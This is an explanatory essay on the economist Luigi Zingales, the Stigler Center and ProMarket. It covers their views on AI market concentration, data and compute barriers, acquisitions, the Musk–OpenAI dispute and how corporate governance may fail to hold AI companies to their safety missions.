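# Luigi Zingales, ProMarket and the Stigler Center on the political economy of AI

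## Zingales, the Stigler Center and ProMarket

Luigi Zingales is an Italian-born economist who teaches finance and entrepreneurship at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. He studies who controls companies, how companies use money to shape the rules that govern them, and how governments use those rules to reward or punish companies.

Artificial intelligence is a new subject for this research. Building a leading AI model takes a great deal of data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), and only a handful of companies have enough of both. These companies promise to restrain themselves, and they also lobby and sell to the governments that might restrain them. Zingales has written about two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is faculty director of the Stigler Center, a research centre at the business school, and much of the discussion comes from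 other people through its conferences, podcast and articles. The center's publication, ProMarket, carries short pieces by scholars, lawyers, officials and journalists, some written in reply to earlier pieces.

### For markets, not for businesses

Zingales joined the Chicago faculty in 1992, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' profile, *Luigi Zingales*, and was president of the American Finance Association in 2014. Much of his work is on corporate governance, the rules and habits that determine who controls a company and whose interests its managers serve. The papers on his faculty page, *Luigi Zingales*, include studies of how common corporate fraud is, whether pollution is profitable, and what purposes companies state in letters to shareholders. With Oliver Hart, a Harvard economist and Nobel laureate, he has proposed ways for shareholders to vote on what their companies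 do. In 2026 the two were surveying legal scholars about fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit.

The rest is mostly political economy, the study of how politics and economic interests shape each other. In a 2022 paper on mobile telephone companies, Mara Faccio and Zingales found that how governments wrote the industry's rules affected competition and prices, and that politically connected operators influenced those rules in their own favor.

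Zingales brought these interests together in two books for general readers. *Saving Capitalism from the Capitalists* (2003), written with his Chicago colleague Raghuram Rajan, argued that established firms are among the most dangerous enemies of free markets because they gain from keeping newcomers out. *A Capitalism for the People* (2012) made a related case about the United States. Both books depend on a distinction between being pro-market and being pro-business, in the sense of favouring existing firms. For example, a law that makes it hard to open a bank helps existing bankers but harms people who want cheaper loans.

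ProMarket takes its name from this distinction. It argues that the two positions fare so differently in politics because "business has very powerful lobbies; competitive markets do not." Everyone gains from competition, but nobody gains enough to pay for lobbying on its behalf.

Someone who is pro-market can want a court to rein in one company and the government to leave another alone. Zingales has done roughly that with AI. The articles listed on his ProMarket author page, *Luigi Zingales*, include one that backs Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and one that condemns the Trump administration's blacklisting of Anthropic.

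### Stigler's theory and Stigler's centre

The idea that business influences government has an earlier Chicago source in George Stigler, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1982. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), he proposed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the rules work mainly for that industry's benefit. Until then, a common view was that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that regulation which fails to do so is a mistake.

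Suppose a licensing rule keeps new firms out of a trade, and prices rise until ten million customers each pay five dollars more a year. Five established firms share the extra $50 million, or $10 million each. A customer has no good reason to spend more than five dollars or an afternoon fighting the rule, but each firm could sensibly spend millions defending it, through campaign donations, lobbyists and experts who supply the regulator with studies. So the rule survives, although the public loses at least as much as the firms gain. Economists call it regulatory capture when public rules or regulators are bent towards the interests of the industry they govern, whether or not anyone is bribed.

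Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took freight from them, while farmers, who used trucks, wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had many trucks and where railway hauls were long, since trucks then competed with trains mainly over short distances. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislatures were simply protecting their highways, so interest groups did not fully explain the limits.

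The theory also explains some later events poorly. Stigler's examples included the federal airline regulator, which had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition, even though most of the big airlines had objected.

Many readers took the article as a case against regulation, reasoning that having no regulator is better than having one that industry will capture. But the article can also be read as giving people who worry about capture a reason to worry about concentrated private power. In the example above, the five firms win because they are few and each has a lot at stake. A more concentrated industry can agree more easily on what to ask for, and it often has more money to lobby with.

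According to the Stigler Center, Stigler founded it in 1977 as the Center for the Study of the Economy and the State, a joint venture between economists and legal scholars, and the university renamed it for him after he died in 1991. Zingales became its director in July 2015 and began refocusing it on capture and other distortions caused by special interests. The centre's *About* page now lists regulatory capture and crony capitalism (business success that depends on political connections) among its main subjects. Most of the centre's money comes from an endowment at the business school, with smaller amounts from individual gifts and foundation grants.

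Sources disagree about Zingales's title. Older profiles and his faculty page call him director, but in November 2026 the Stigler Center's *Meet Our Team* page listed him as faculty director and Rachel Piontek as executive director. Piontek joined the centre in 2018 and became executive director in 2025. She runs the organisation, and he remains its academic head. The centre's *2026 Conference* page shortens her title to "Director", which makes it look as though she had replaced him.

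### What ProMarket publishes

ProMarket covers subjects including antitrust, regulatory capture, corporate governance and money in politics. It published 257 articles in 2024, and academics write most of its pieces. In the *Write For Us* guidelines, the editors ask for 1,500 to 2,000 words in plain English, for readers with a college education but no specialist training. They welcome summaries of new research, analyses of current issues, replies to earlier articles and book reviews. They reject the vast majority of submissions clearly written wholly or partly by AI, because they find such prose vague and its arguments incoherent, but they recommend AI for proofreading and criticising drafts.

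Andy Shi, the managing editor, runs production and development. Matt Hodapp, the Stigler Center's director of strategic communications, directs content strategy for ProMarket and the podcast. Zingales sits on a five-member editorial board with Shi, the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri, the journalist Bethany McLean and Guy Rolnik, who teaches strategic management at Booth. When somebody asks for a retraction, the board decides whether to send the complaint to an expert referee, and then follows the referee's advice. The editors decide which submissions to accept.

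Publication in ProMarket is not evidence that Zingales chose an article or agrees with it. ProMarket's *Pro-Market Policy* states that posts represent the opinions of their writers, not those of the university, the business school or its faculty. For pieces under the ProMarket byline, staff instead prepare short factual summaries of other people's work or accounts of events that the centre sponsors.

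ProMarket requires authors to name every party with a financial interest in the article that has paid them significant sums over the past three years, including consulting fees, grants and lecture income. An economist who criticised Google after consulting for Microsoft would have to name Microsoft. Help in kind, such as access to data, also counts, which matters because companies hold much of the data that researchers in this field want to study. If an author's employer takes money from anyone with a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject, the author must name that funder. ProMarket also asks for the employer's five largest funders, whatever their interest. The rules also cover spouses and partners. An author bound by a confidentiality agreement must say so and describe the payer as closely as the agreement permits, and the editors may drop the piece if the description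 is too vague.

These measures inform readers about conflicts of interest but don't keep conflicted authors out, and they rely on authors to report their own conflicts. They also leave a gap, because ProMarket lets current and former insiders write anonymously in "The Insider Column", where readers have only the editorial board's guarantee that the author is authentic and reliable.

A softer version applies to people who speak at the centre's events. In a notice before the 2025 antitrust conference, ProMarket (2025) explained that the centre encourages speakers to disclose, before their first statement, any support of $10,000 or more from interested parties. They should also mention any third party that had the right to review their remarks. In the same notice, the centre disclosed that, beyond its endowment, it had taken $10,000 from the Knight Foundation for the conference. In 2025 Zingales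 and five co-authors also circulated a working paper on how conflicts of interest affect trust in academic work.

### The conferences, from concentration to AI

In 2017 the centre held a conference called *Is There a Concentration Problem in America?* The question was pointed because Chicago economists and lawyers had done much, from the 1970s on, to persuade American courts that large firms are often just efficient ones. Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure of the Chicago school, was a keynote speaker.

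The 2018 conference covered digital platforms and their market power, meaning a firm's ability to set prices or terms that competition would otherwise prevent. According to the Stigler Center's *Antitrust Conference Series* page, participants came to agree that the problems needed a policy response, and the centre formed a committee. The 2019 conference discussed the committee's initial conclusions, and its final report followed. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in 2022 that the centre "gave credibility and respectability to a set of questions" that had lacked them. The centre quotes this in its publicity, but Khan's keynote speeches there in 2022 and 2024 suggest that her regard was real.

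*Monopolies and Politics*, a series that ran through 2020 and 2021, was the first of the conferences to have politics in its title. The next three conferences focused more on competition law. In 2023, speakers debated what should come after the consumer welfare standard, the doctrine that antitrust should judge business conduct by its effect on consumers, chiefly through prices. The 2024 conference covered antitrust and the spread of innovation.

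The 2025 conference, *Economic Concentration and the Marketplace of Ideas*, extended concerns about concentration from markets for goods to the production of knowledge. Its organisers, Zingales and Rolnik, asked whether concentrated wealth biases the newspapers, universities and think tanks it funds. In a keynote, Andrew Ferguson, then the FTC's chairman, warned that concentration among digital platforms may threaten free speech. AI was a small part of the programme. The agenda of the Stigler Center's *2025 Antitrust and Competition Conference* includes an hour on how algorithms and AI are changing democracy, with topics including generative AI in search engines and manipulation through fine-tuning (further training that changes a model's behaviour). Zingales was not on that panel, but he appeared with the Columbia law professor Tim Wu in a session on monopolies and democracy and gave the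 closing remarks.

The Stigler Center's conference and ProMarket share contributors. For the 2025 conference, the center invited academic pieces of up to 2,000 words, about the length of a ProMarket article. ProMarket (2024) announced that it would publish the best pieces and that their authors would discuss their ideas in Chicago.

In April 2026 Zingales and Rolnik organised *Can Capitalism Be Popular?* In its description, the Stigler Center claims there is "increasing consensus" that American capitalism of the last 50 years has not worked for most Americans, though this claim is more a premise for debate than a finding. The organisers asked which reforms could stop firms from extracting rents (income above what competition would allow) while encouraging long-term innovation and spreading political power more widely.

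On 6 and 7 November 2026, the centre held a smaller, invitation-only meeting on crony capitalism in twenty-first-century America with the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists. Zingales was one of four organisers. The Stigler Center's programme describes a loop in which wealth pays for political careers and shapes what the public hears, and the resulting power protects the wealth. Scholars were to present papers on very large campaign donors and hidden corporate lobbying. The organisers scheduled Zingales to moderate a lunch panel on cronyism in the Trump administration and Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, to give the keynote.

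ProMarket has announced a conference titled *Will AI Kill Markets (and Democracy)?* for 15 and 16 April 2027, with papers due on 1 December 2026. AI had previously been the subject of a single panel. Zingales also linked capitalism and democracy in his 2026 *Fordham Law Review* article, "Why Capitalism Needs Democracy and Democracy Needs Capitalism".

### Capitalisn't

Zingales launched the podcast *Capitalisn't* in January 2018. An older UChicago News profile, *Luigi Zingales*, links the show to the economist Kate Waldock, his first co-host. He now hosts it with Bethany McLean, a contributing editor at *Vanity Fair* known for her early reporting on the energy company Enron. She also sits on ProMarket's editorial board. The Stigler Center describes the podcast's purpose as explaining how capitalism goes wrong and what might fix it. In a typical episode, the hosts question a guest and then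 discuss the answers with each other.

The podcast is the fullest record of how Zingales thinks aloud, but it needs more care than his articles because a host may put an argument to a guest to test it. A question from Zingales is therefore weaker evidence of his opinion than a conclusion he states in his own name, and his guests' views are not necessarily his. In November 2026 the guest was Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University and a Nobel laureate. According to the summary on Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* page, Mokyr is less worried about AI than about the social and political institutions around it.

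## Data, computing power and competition in AI

Economists disagree about how far control of data and computing power protects established technology companies from competition, and Zingales has changed his mind about part of the question.

### How data can entrench a firm

In April 2026 Zingales discussed data with Tano Santos, a finance professor at Columbia. Columbia Business School's summary of the event mostly reports the two speakers jointly, so it is weaker evidence of Zingales's views than his own papers are.

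They began with what economists call the knowledge problem. Knowledge of what people want and what things cost to make is scattered among millions of people, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather it. Prices convey much of this knowledge instead. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin even if they never hear about the mine.

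Only a search engine's owner can see what all its users looked for and which results they chose, whereas prices are visible to everyone. Santos and Zingales noted that digital platforms and algorithms make it easier to collect and spread data, but also easier for large companies to keep information to themselves. A few firms may then keep knowledge that many others could use.

Data is a non-rival good, meaning that one user can use it without leaving less for others. Any number of companies can train a model on the same medical records, but the owner can still refuse them access. Zingales (2022), in *Regulating big tech*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, described how exclusive control of data entrenches a firm. A service with many users collects more data than its rivals and improves by applying machine learning to it, which attracts more users, who generate more data.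 A newcomer with a cleverer design lacks this data and can't compensate by charging less if the established service is free. Data from one market can also help a firm enter another. AngelList, which matched investors with start-ups, learned what staff the start-ups needed and then opened a recruitment service.

If governments simply make companies share data, companies may stop collecting it. In an invented example, a data set costs 50 to collect and earns its owner 60, a profit of 10. If a rival gets a free copy, the two compete and each earns 35, while users gain 30 from lower prices and better services. The data now produces 100 in total instead of 60. But the owner earns only 35 on data that cost 50, so it loses money unless someone pays it at least 15. A company that foresees this won't collect the data, and then nobody gains.

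With these numbers the two firms could solve the problem themselves. The owner would lose 25 by sharing and the rival would gain 35, so a price of 30 would leave both better off. Suppose instead that competition is fiercer and each firm would earn only 25. Even if users still gain only 30, sharing raises the total to 80. But the owner would lose 35 and the rival would gain 25, so no price would leave both better off. Users, who would benefit most from the deal, take no part in negotiating it.

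Data ownership rules matter most in cases like this. The Columbia summary suggests that new property rights and institutions may work better than redistribution or heavier intervention. Zingales had sketched such a rule in 2022, under which data would become available to everyone after a set period, possibly a very short one, much as inventions do when patents expire. He expected the rule to discourage little data collection, because most data is a by-product of other business and its only cost is storage, so the 50 in the example might really be 5.

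Privacy is harder to deal with. Zingales suggested letting people pay a fee to keep their data out of the pool. He also favoured removing names from the data, but admitted that a clever analyst can often restore them. He gave his own household as an example, since it is probably the only one in its postcode that spends heavily on flights to Italy.

### The kill zone

A newcomer can also fail because everyone expects a larger company to buy it. *Kill Zone* (Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan, 2020) explained why this expectation might discourage start-ups around dominant digital platforms, even though founders and investors often hope to sell at a high price. Investors use the term "kill zone" for areas of business so close to a dominant company that start-ups there struggle to find funding. The paper studied Google and Facebook, not AI developers.

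In the model, an established platform faces a newcomer with better technology. App designers decide whether to adapt their apps to the newcomer, which takes effort. Ordinary customers then look at how many designers have moved, both as a sign of quality and because a platform with more apps is more useful. Suppose the effort of adapting an app is equivalent to 3 units of benefit for a designer, and using the better technology gives her 1 unit a year. If she expects the newcomer to stay independent for five years, she switches. If she expects the established platform to buy it after two, she waits, because the buyer will build the new technology into its own platform and her app will then run on it without being adapted.

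When many designers wait, the newcomer attracts few customers and is worth little on its own. The buyer can then get it cheaply, and investors who foresee the low price put in less money at the start. A founder could promise never to sell, but investors and designers have little reason to believe her when selling would make her the most money. A ban on such mergers would make the promise credible, but customers would stay divided between two platforms and some would go without the better technology.

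Zingales and colleagues studied the nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each between 2006 and 2018. Google bought seven of them. For each company, they found similar start-ups in PitchBook, a database of private investments, and measured those start-ups' share of all venture capital invested in software. In the three years after a purchase, that share fell by over 40%. Their share of software venture capital deals fell by over 20%.

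They also examined 178 large software acquisitions by other buyers. In the paper's regressions, investment near the targets fell after these acquisitions too, but it fell about three times as much after Google's and Facebook's. Chicago Booth's popular summary makes the contrast look starker by saying that investment near the other buyers' targets grew.

Perhaps founders had built near-copies of the target in the hope of selling to the same buyer, and investors gave up on them once the buyer had chosen. The authors therefore looked separately at start-ups only moderately similar to the target and found a comparable drop.

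Nine deals are still a small sample. *Monopoly Myths* (2020), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes breaking up technology companies, collected other objections. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute checked the nine deals against five assumptions he found in the model, such as that the target makes a better version of the buyer's product. By his count, five deals met none and four met only one. ITIF added that total venture investment had grown strongly, and that investors are wise to avoid mature markets such as search.

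Jamison's objection weakens the paper's explanation more than its data, because investment fell even if the model is wrong about why. The growth of venture capital doesn't refute the paper either, since the paper measured shares of the total, although money may have moved to better uses. ITIF also reported contrary evidence from Etla, a Finnish research institute, which found fewer new entrants and less venture capital in markets where the large technology companies had bought firms. I think the kill zone is plausible for platforms but unproven. This is close to the authors' own view that it would be premature to base antitrust policy on their model and limited evidence.

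The case is even weaker for AI. Someone who uses one chatbot can try another within minutes and doesn't need friends to move too. Software firms that build on a developer's model do face costs when they change supplier, and they might avoid a developer that looked likely to be bought, but the paper has no data on these firms.

### Compute and the partnerships

Compute is a barrier to entry because developers must pay for it before they have a model to sell. Some companies that rent out compute also make competing models. In a 2024 ProMarket article, the antitrust scholar John Kirkwood explained that start-ups still ally with these technology giants because a giant can supply money, compute, specialised chips and customers faster than a start-up could find them elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, turned to Microsoft for $13 billion.

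Kirkwood listed six ways in which these alliances could harm competition. The larger partner might drop a start-up's product that competes with its own, or slow its development. The partners might raise prices together, or hold down the pay of specialists who have few other potential employers. A cloud company might press the start-up to withhold its best model from a rival cloud, or use the start-up's technology to dominate a new market. Kirkwood knew of no alliance that had eliminated a product or led to collusion on prices.

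Other deals are closer to takeovers. In what Alexandros Kazimirov calls a quasi-merger, a large company hires most of a start-up's staff and licenses its technology, while the start-up survives as a separate firm. In ProMarket, he described three such deals from 2024: Google's with Character, Microsoft's with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept. All three start-ups had been developing language models, and afterwards they worked only on applications. In *Mergers and Cooptive Acquisitions*, Kazimirov (2026) points out that such deals are difficult for the authorities because they cannot use court orders to stop engineers from changing jobs.

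Kazimirov wants AI markets to remain contestable, meaning open enough for a newcomer to take customers from the leaders. He proposes that a company that absorbs one developer in this way should give up a proportionate amount of control over others. For example, if Google takes Character's engineers, it might have to loosen its ties to Anthropic.

This remedy doesn't work for chips, which every developer depends on. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reportedly paid $20 billion in a quasi-merger with Groq, which investors had valued at about $7 billion a few months earlier. Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's for running finished models. In a later ProMarket article, Kazimirov conceded that Nvidia has no comparable ties to direct rivals that it could give up, and he thought government action was unlikely.

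### From a digital authority to structural separation

Competition authorities distinguish conduct remedies from structural remedies. A conduct remedy orders a firm to behave in a certain way, for example to let rivals connect to its network. A structural remedy changes who owns what, for example by separating businesses or blocking a merger.

In 2019 the Stigler Center's committee on digital platforms proposed a new federal regulator, the Digital Authority. Jones, announcing the committee's report for Chicago Booth, quoted Zingales as wanting to reduce the platforms' harms without losing their "enormous benefits". Zingales and the Yale economist Fiona Scott Morton later defended the proposal in ProMarket. They wrote that the authority could set standards for moving data between competing services and making those services work together. They added that it could also enforce rules against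 buying up one young rival after another, and might act faster than the courts.

They were answering Neil Chilson, a former FTC official, who had warned in the *Washington Post* that the companies would capture such an agency. They replied that by his logic the United States should also abolish the Food and Drug Administration, and that the risk of capture should be weighed against the harm of doing nothing. To reduce the risk, they suggested placing the authority inside the FTC, rotating its staff and restricting moves between the agency and the industry. This is a fair reply to someone who considers only the drawbacks of regulation, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would work against companies as rich as Google. By 2022 Zingales himself doubted that national governments would regulate these companies well, and he hoped instead for an international body.

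Fortune reported in July 2019 that Zingales thought breaking up the companies was not the answer and preferred smaller, targeted laws. That is the reporter's paraphrase, but it fits his quoted remarks, in which he called what the companies had done "by and large" fantastic and objected to their excessive power. He also mentioned that the United States had traditionally not let a company both run a marketplace and sell in it, as Amazon does.

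In the 2022 paper he called for "structural interventions", by which he meant data sharing and interoperability, though these are usually classed as conduct remedies. Interoperability lets customers of competing services reach each other. A Verizon customer can call an AT&T customer, so nobody has to join the largest phone network, whereas someone who leaves Facebook loses touch with the people who stay.

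Zingales went further in December 2025, when Tim Wu was the guest on *Capitalisn't* (transcript in Chicago Booth Review, *Are Big Tech’s Regulators ‘Cowards’?*, 2025). He first proposed forcing Facebook, X and "everybody" to interoperate. Wu liked the idea but warned that a company can sabotage a connection it doesn't want. Zingales agreed that incentives were the problem. He had sat on the board of an Italian telecoms company and had seen how the owner of a network tries to hold back the competitors that use it. He proposed that a third party own the network, and asked why judges, regulators and legislators were so afraid of structural separation.

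His view moved from a preference for lighter measures to open support for a structural remedy. The change is smaller than it looks, because separating a network from the services that run on it is narrower than splitting a company into competing pieces, and it resembles the old rule about marketplaces that he had cited in 2019. He didn't say in the episode that he had changed his mind. He was also talking about platforms, and did not propose separating AI developers from their compute suppliers.

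Later in the episode, Zingales discussed Meta's court victory over the FTC, which had tried to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp years after allowing them. He concluded that agencies should block harmful mergers when they are proposed. Many economists consider it worse to block a good merger than to allow a bad one, because authorities can always reverse a bad one later. Zingales replied that they can't do so within a reasonable time, and noted that AT&T's monopoly took 90 years to undo.

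### Is AI a free-for-all?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan called AI "a free-for-all" and thinks the whole discussion starts from a false picture of the market. Chicago Booth Review's *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025) is the transcript of a *Capitalisn't* episode that replayed an interview with him from over a year earlier. He said that even $50 million was not much of a barrier, that training costs were falling, and that freely available models were getting very good. He suspected that the leading companies liked to appear further ahead than they were. He thought the best argument against his view was that OpenAI had training data that others lacked.

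Zingales disagreed in the original interview. He said that in a competitive market OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft, and that when employees threatened to leave with its chief executive, Sam Altman, it could have replaced them. He saw the market as an oligopoly, with only a few sellers. By February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported matching OpenAI's performance at a fraction of the cost, and Zingales said he had been wrong about barriers to entry. Bethany McLean was less sure, and asked whether newcomers could overtake OpenAI or only follow it. She also asked why the large companies were planning to spend more if DeepSeek had shown how to spend less. Zingales answered that leaders spend more when rivals get close.

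Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make the fullest case on Mullainathan's side. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two, such as a town's water supply. AI looks like one because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that the training cost matters only in relation to sales, and that a $1 billion training cost is modest for a company expected to take in $13 billion a year. They also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, but in late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, excluding earlier research. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later.

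Goldstein and Salib consider user data almost irrelevant to progress in AI. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Good problems matter more for this than a large number of users. If that is right, the feedback loop between users and data that entrenches a search engine is weak in AI, and private data matters mainly where a model needs particular records, such as a hospital's. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power for now, because some profit for leading developers rewards innovation. But they leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument and accept that those markets look more concentrated.

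The facts as of late 2026 partly support each side. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Anthropic and OpenAI began as start-ups, which counts against the idea that the older technology giants dominate the field, although both took money from those giants.

Competing at the frontier now costs far more than it did in Mullainathan's figures. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported that the company had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, though quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. Some of this computing will serve customers, so not all of it is a cost of entry. But a newcomer must still persuade investors to take a very large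 risk before it has comparable income.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. Customers who can accept a slightly older model therefore have plenty of choice, as Goldstein and Salib predicted. To answer McLean's question, though, the newcomers have so far followed the leaders.

Companies that follow the leaders may also depend on them. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters cited a US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two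 people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, new companies can enter cheaply only until the leaders manage to prevent copying. Zingales probably conceded too much in 2025, because the "free-for-all" he described is in the market for models a few months old, while the frontier is still an "oligopoly".

Antitrust may be a poor tool even for an oligopoly. In Capitalisn't's *Why Matthew Yglesias Is Skeptical Of Anti-Monopoly Policies* (2025), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that the anti-monopoly movement ignores basic trade-offs and uses competition law to address every kind of grievance. His example was Lina Khan's proposal to cap the price of beer at New York stadiums, which he expected to raise ticket prices. According to the summary from ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Zingales replied that concentrated industries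 gain political power even when their prices are efficient, citing banking and tobacco as precedents. His argument would still apply if AI became cheaper, but a court that judges mergers by their effect on consumers could give it little weight.

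## Why a company's promises may not bind it

When competition does not restrain an AI company, its own promises might. OpenAI made unusually strong ones. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and stated in its founding document that its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to open-source it "when applicable". In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In 2023 it kept the design of its GPT-4 model secret. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had contributed $38 million, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in early 2024.

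### The donated building

In March 2024 Zingales took Musk's side in a ProMarket article, "Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI". He wrote as an economist and gave no opinion on whether Musk would win. He imagined that Musk had given a charity a $50 million building to teach orphans for free, and that the charity had used it for an expensive, for-profit nursery for the rich. Nobody, he argued, would dispute that Musk was in the right. Zingales thought OpenAI had done much the same, and that the case against it looked less clear only because binding terms are harder to write for a future technology than for a school.

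He expected two harms if nobody brought and won such a case. Donors who cannot trust a charity to use their money as promised will give less. Founders of ordinary businesses may also start them as charities, because donations are tax-deductible. A donor taxed at 40% who gives $10 million saves $4 million in tax, which the government loses. When the charity becomes a business, taxpayers have in effect covered two fifths of its seed money but own none of the business.

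The analogy is imperfect. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who also wrote about the lawsuit for ProMarket, noted evidence that Musk himself had thought OpenAI should be partly for-profit. This would weaken Musk's complaint, just as a donor would have a weaker complaint if he had once discussed opening a nursery in the building.

Zingales thought a more important weakness was the difficulty of creating an efficient organisation that pursues anything besides profit. In an ordinary company, stock options reward managers for good results, shareholders can vote out bad directors, and an outsider can buy a badly run firm. A pure nonprofit has no shareholders, so it lacks all three checks. However, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, report that businesses owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark, generally perform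 about as well financially as comparable companies. These businesses resemble OpenAI after 2019 more than they resemble a pure nonprofit, so they don't refute Zingales, but they suggest that an owner with a mission need not make a company inefficient.

Many American states offer a compromise, the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a social purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. Anthropic is one. Zingales objected that the form "enables but does not constrain" the board, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

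Suppose an AI company's directors read the safety tests, discuss them for an afternoon and release a model that some shareholders consider dangerous. If those shareholders sue, the judge will ask whether the directors informed themselves and whether any of them had a conflict of interest, not whether the release was wise. Directors must weigh the social purpose, but a court will rarely find that they gave it too little weight. Zingales concluded that the form works while a socially minded founder is in charge, as at the clothing company Patagonia, but fails when the founder leaves or changes their mind.

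Zingales had supported a new regulator, the Digital Authority, for digital platforms. For OpenAI, he asked for changes to corporate and tax law but did not call for antitrust action, although Microsoft was financing the company. He didn't say what the new laws should contain. His work with Oliver Hart is more specific about the problem and possible solutions.

### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure leads a company to abandon its social aims even when its shareholders value them. Suppose an AI company has 100 shareholders, each with one share worth $10, and a costly safety practice that each shareholder values at $3. A bidder offers $11 a share and says he will drop the practice. If he succeeds, each shareholder gains $1 but loses a practice she values at $3.

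They all sell anyway. The bidder needs 51 shares, so one shareholder's decision changes the outcome only if exactly 50 of the other 99 sell. If she thinks the chance of that is 2%, selling earns her a dollar and costs her, on average, 6 cents' worth of safety. The other shareholders make the same calculation, so the practice ends.

If the shareholders voted on the bid, they would all vote against it. A single vote also matters only when the others are almost evenly split. In all other cases, a shareholder gains nothing by voting yes, because she gets the extra dollar only if the bid passes, however she votes. When her vote decides the outcome, she is choosing between $1 and $3.

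In the model in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), the bidder also threatens to pay a lower price to buy out anyone who refuses its offer, which makes refusing even worse. The shareholders care about harm to other people only when they feel responsible for it, so someone might happily own tobacco shares and still vote against selling cigarettes to children.

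For the same reason, nobody buys a harmful company to clean it up, though a takeover can make a clean company dirty. In the paper's example, a polluting company makes $150 and a clean one makes $100. A buyer who paid $150 for the polluting company and cleaned it up would lose $50.

Hart and Zingales said that such unrestricted takeovers no longer happen in the United States. Court decisions have made it hard to pay reluctant sellers much less, and many companies have "poison pills", defences that in effect make a bidder win a shareholder vote first. They thought some drift might continue because boards and fund managers believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. This claim is weaker than the model's and depends on that belief.

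### Letting shareholders vote

If shareholders would vote to keep a safety practice but give it up when they sell their shares, companies should ask them to vote more often. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales recommend this mainly for harms that a company can prevent more easily than its shareholders can undo. In their example, the retailer Costco could stop using antibiotics on chickens at a cost of 120, which would bring other people health benefits worth 180. If Costco had three equal shareholders, each would lose 40. A shareholder would vote to stop only if she gave other people's welfare, including that of the other shareholders, more than 40% of the weight she gave her own. With 100 shareholders, each would lose 1.2, and a weight of 2% would be enough.

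This reasoning implies that widely held companies should be the easiest to keep honest, but that result depends on an assumption that Hart and Zingales deliberately avoided in 2017. They supposed then that a shareholder feels responsible only for her own fraction of the harm. Under that assumption, the number of shareholders makes no difference, and each would need a weight of more than two thirds. Spreading the ownership of an AI company widely might therefore do little for safety.

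Most people own shares through funds, which vote on their behalf. Hart and Zingales suggest that funds could let investors direct the votes by choosing among ready-made voting guidelines, or could poll investors and vote accordingly. A fund could also publish its policy in advance, for example by promising to support any climate resolution that costs up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide. Hart and Zingales would prefer the results of shareholder votes to be binding, but the social and environmental resolutions they discuss are only advisory.

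A vote protects a social aim only if most voters share it. If the median shareholder (half care more about the aim and half care less) mainly wants money, the company will pursue profit. Hart and Zingales accept this because they want companies to serve shareholders' welfare, which includes shareholders' concern for others. People who own no shares get no vote, even if an AI system might harm them.

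Competition makes the choice harder even for shareholders who do care. They may fear that if their company is careful, a careless rival will take its customers and do more damage. Hart and Zingales asked whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but did not settle it.

### Who could enforce an AI company's purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power so that their boards could put safety first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that this left the companies exposed to other people who wanted profit. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for groups that, like OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, have a share in a company's future profits and are hard to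 replace.

This explains how drift can happen in a private company that nobody is trying to take over, so it fits OpenAI better than the 2017 model does. But the employees may also have been loyal to Altman or distrusted the board, and the episode doesn't show how much they were motivated by money.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees were to gain the power to elect most of the company's directors. The trustees are meant to keep the board to its mission, but someone must also be able to challenge them. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company can sue the trustees, as can groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough. According to the chapter, shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable.

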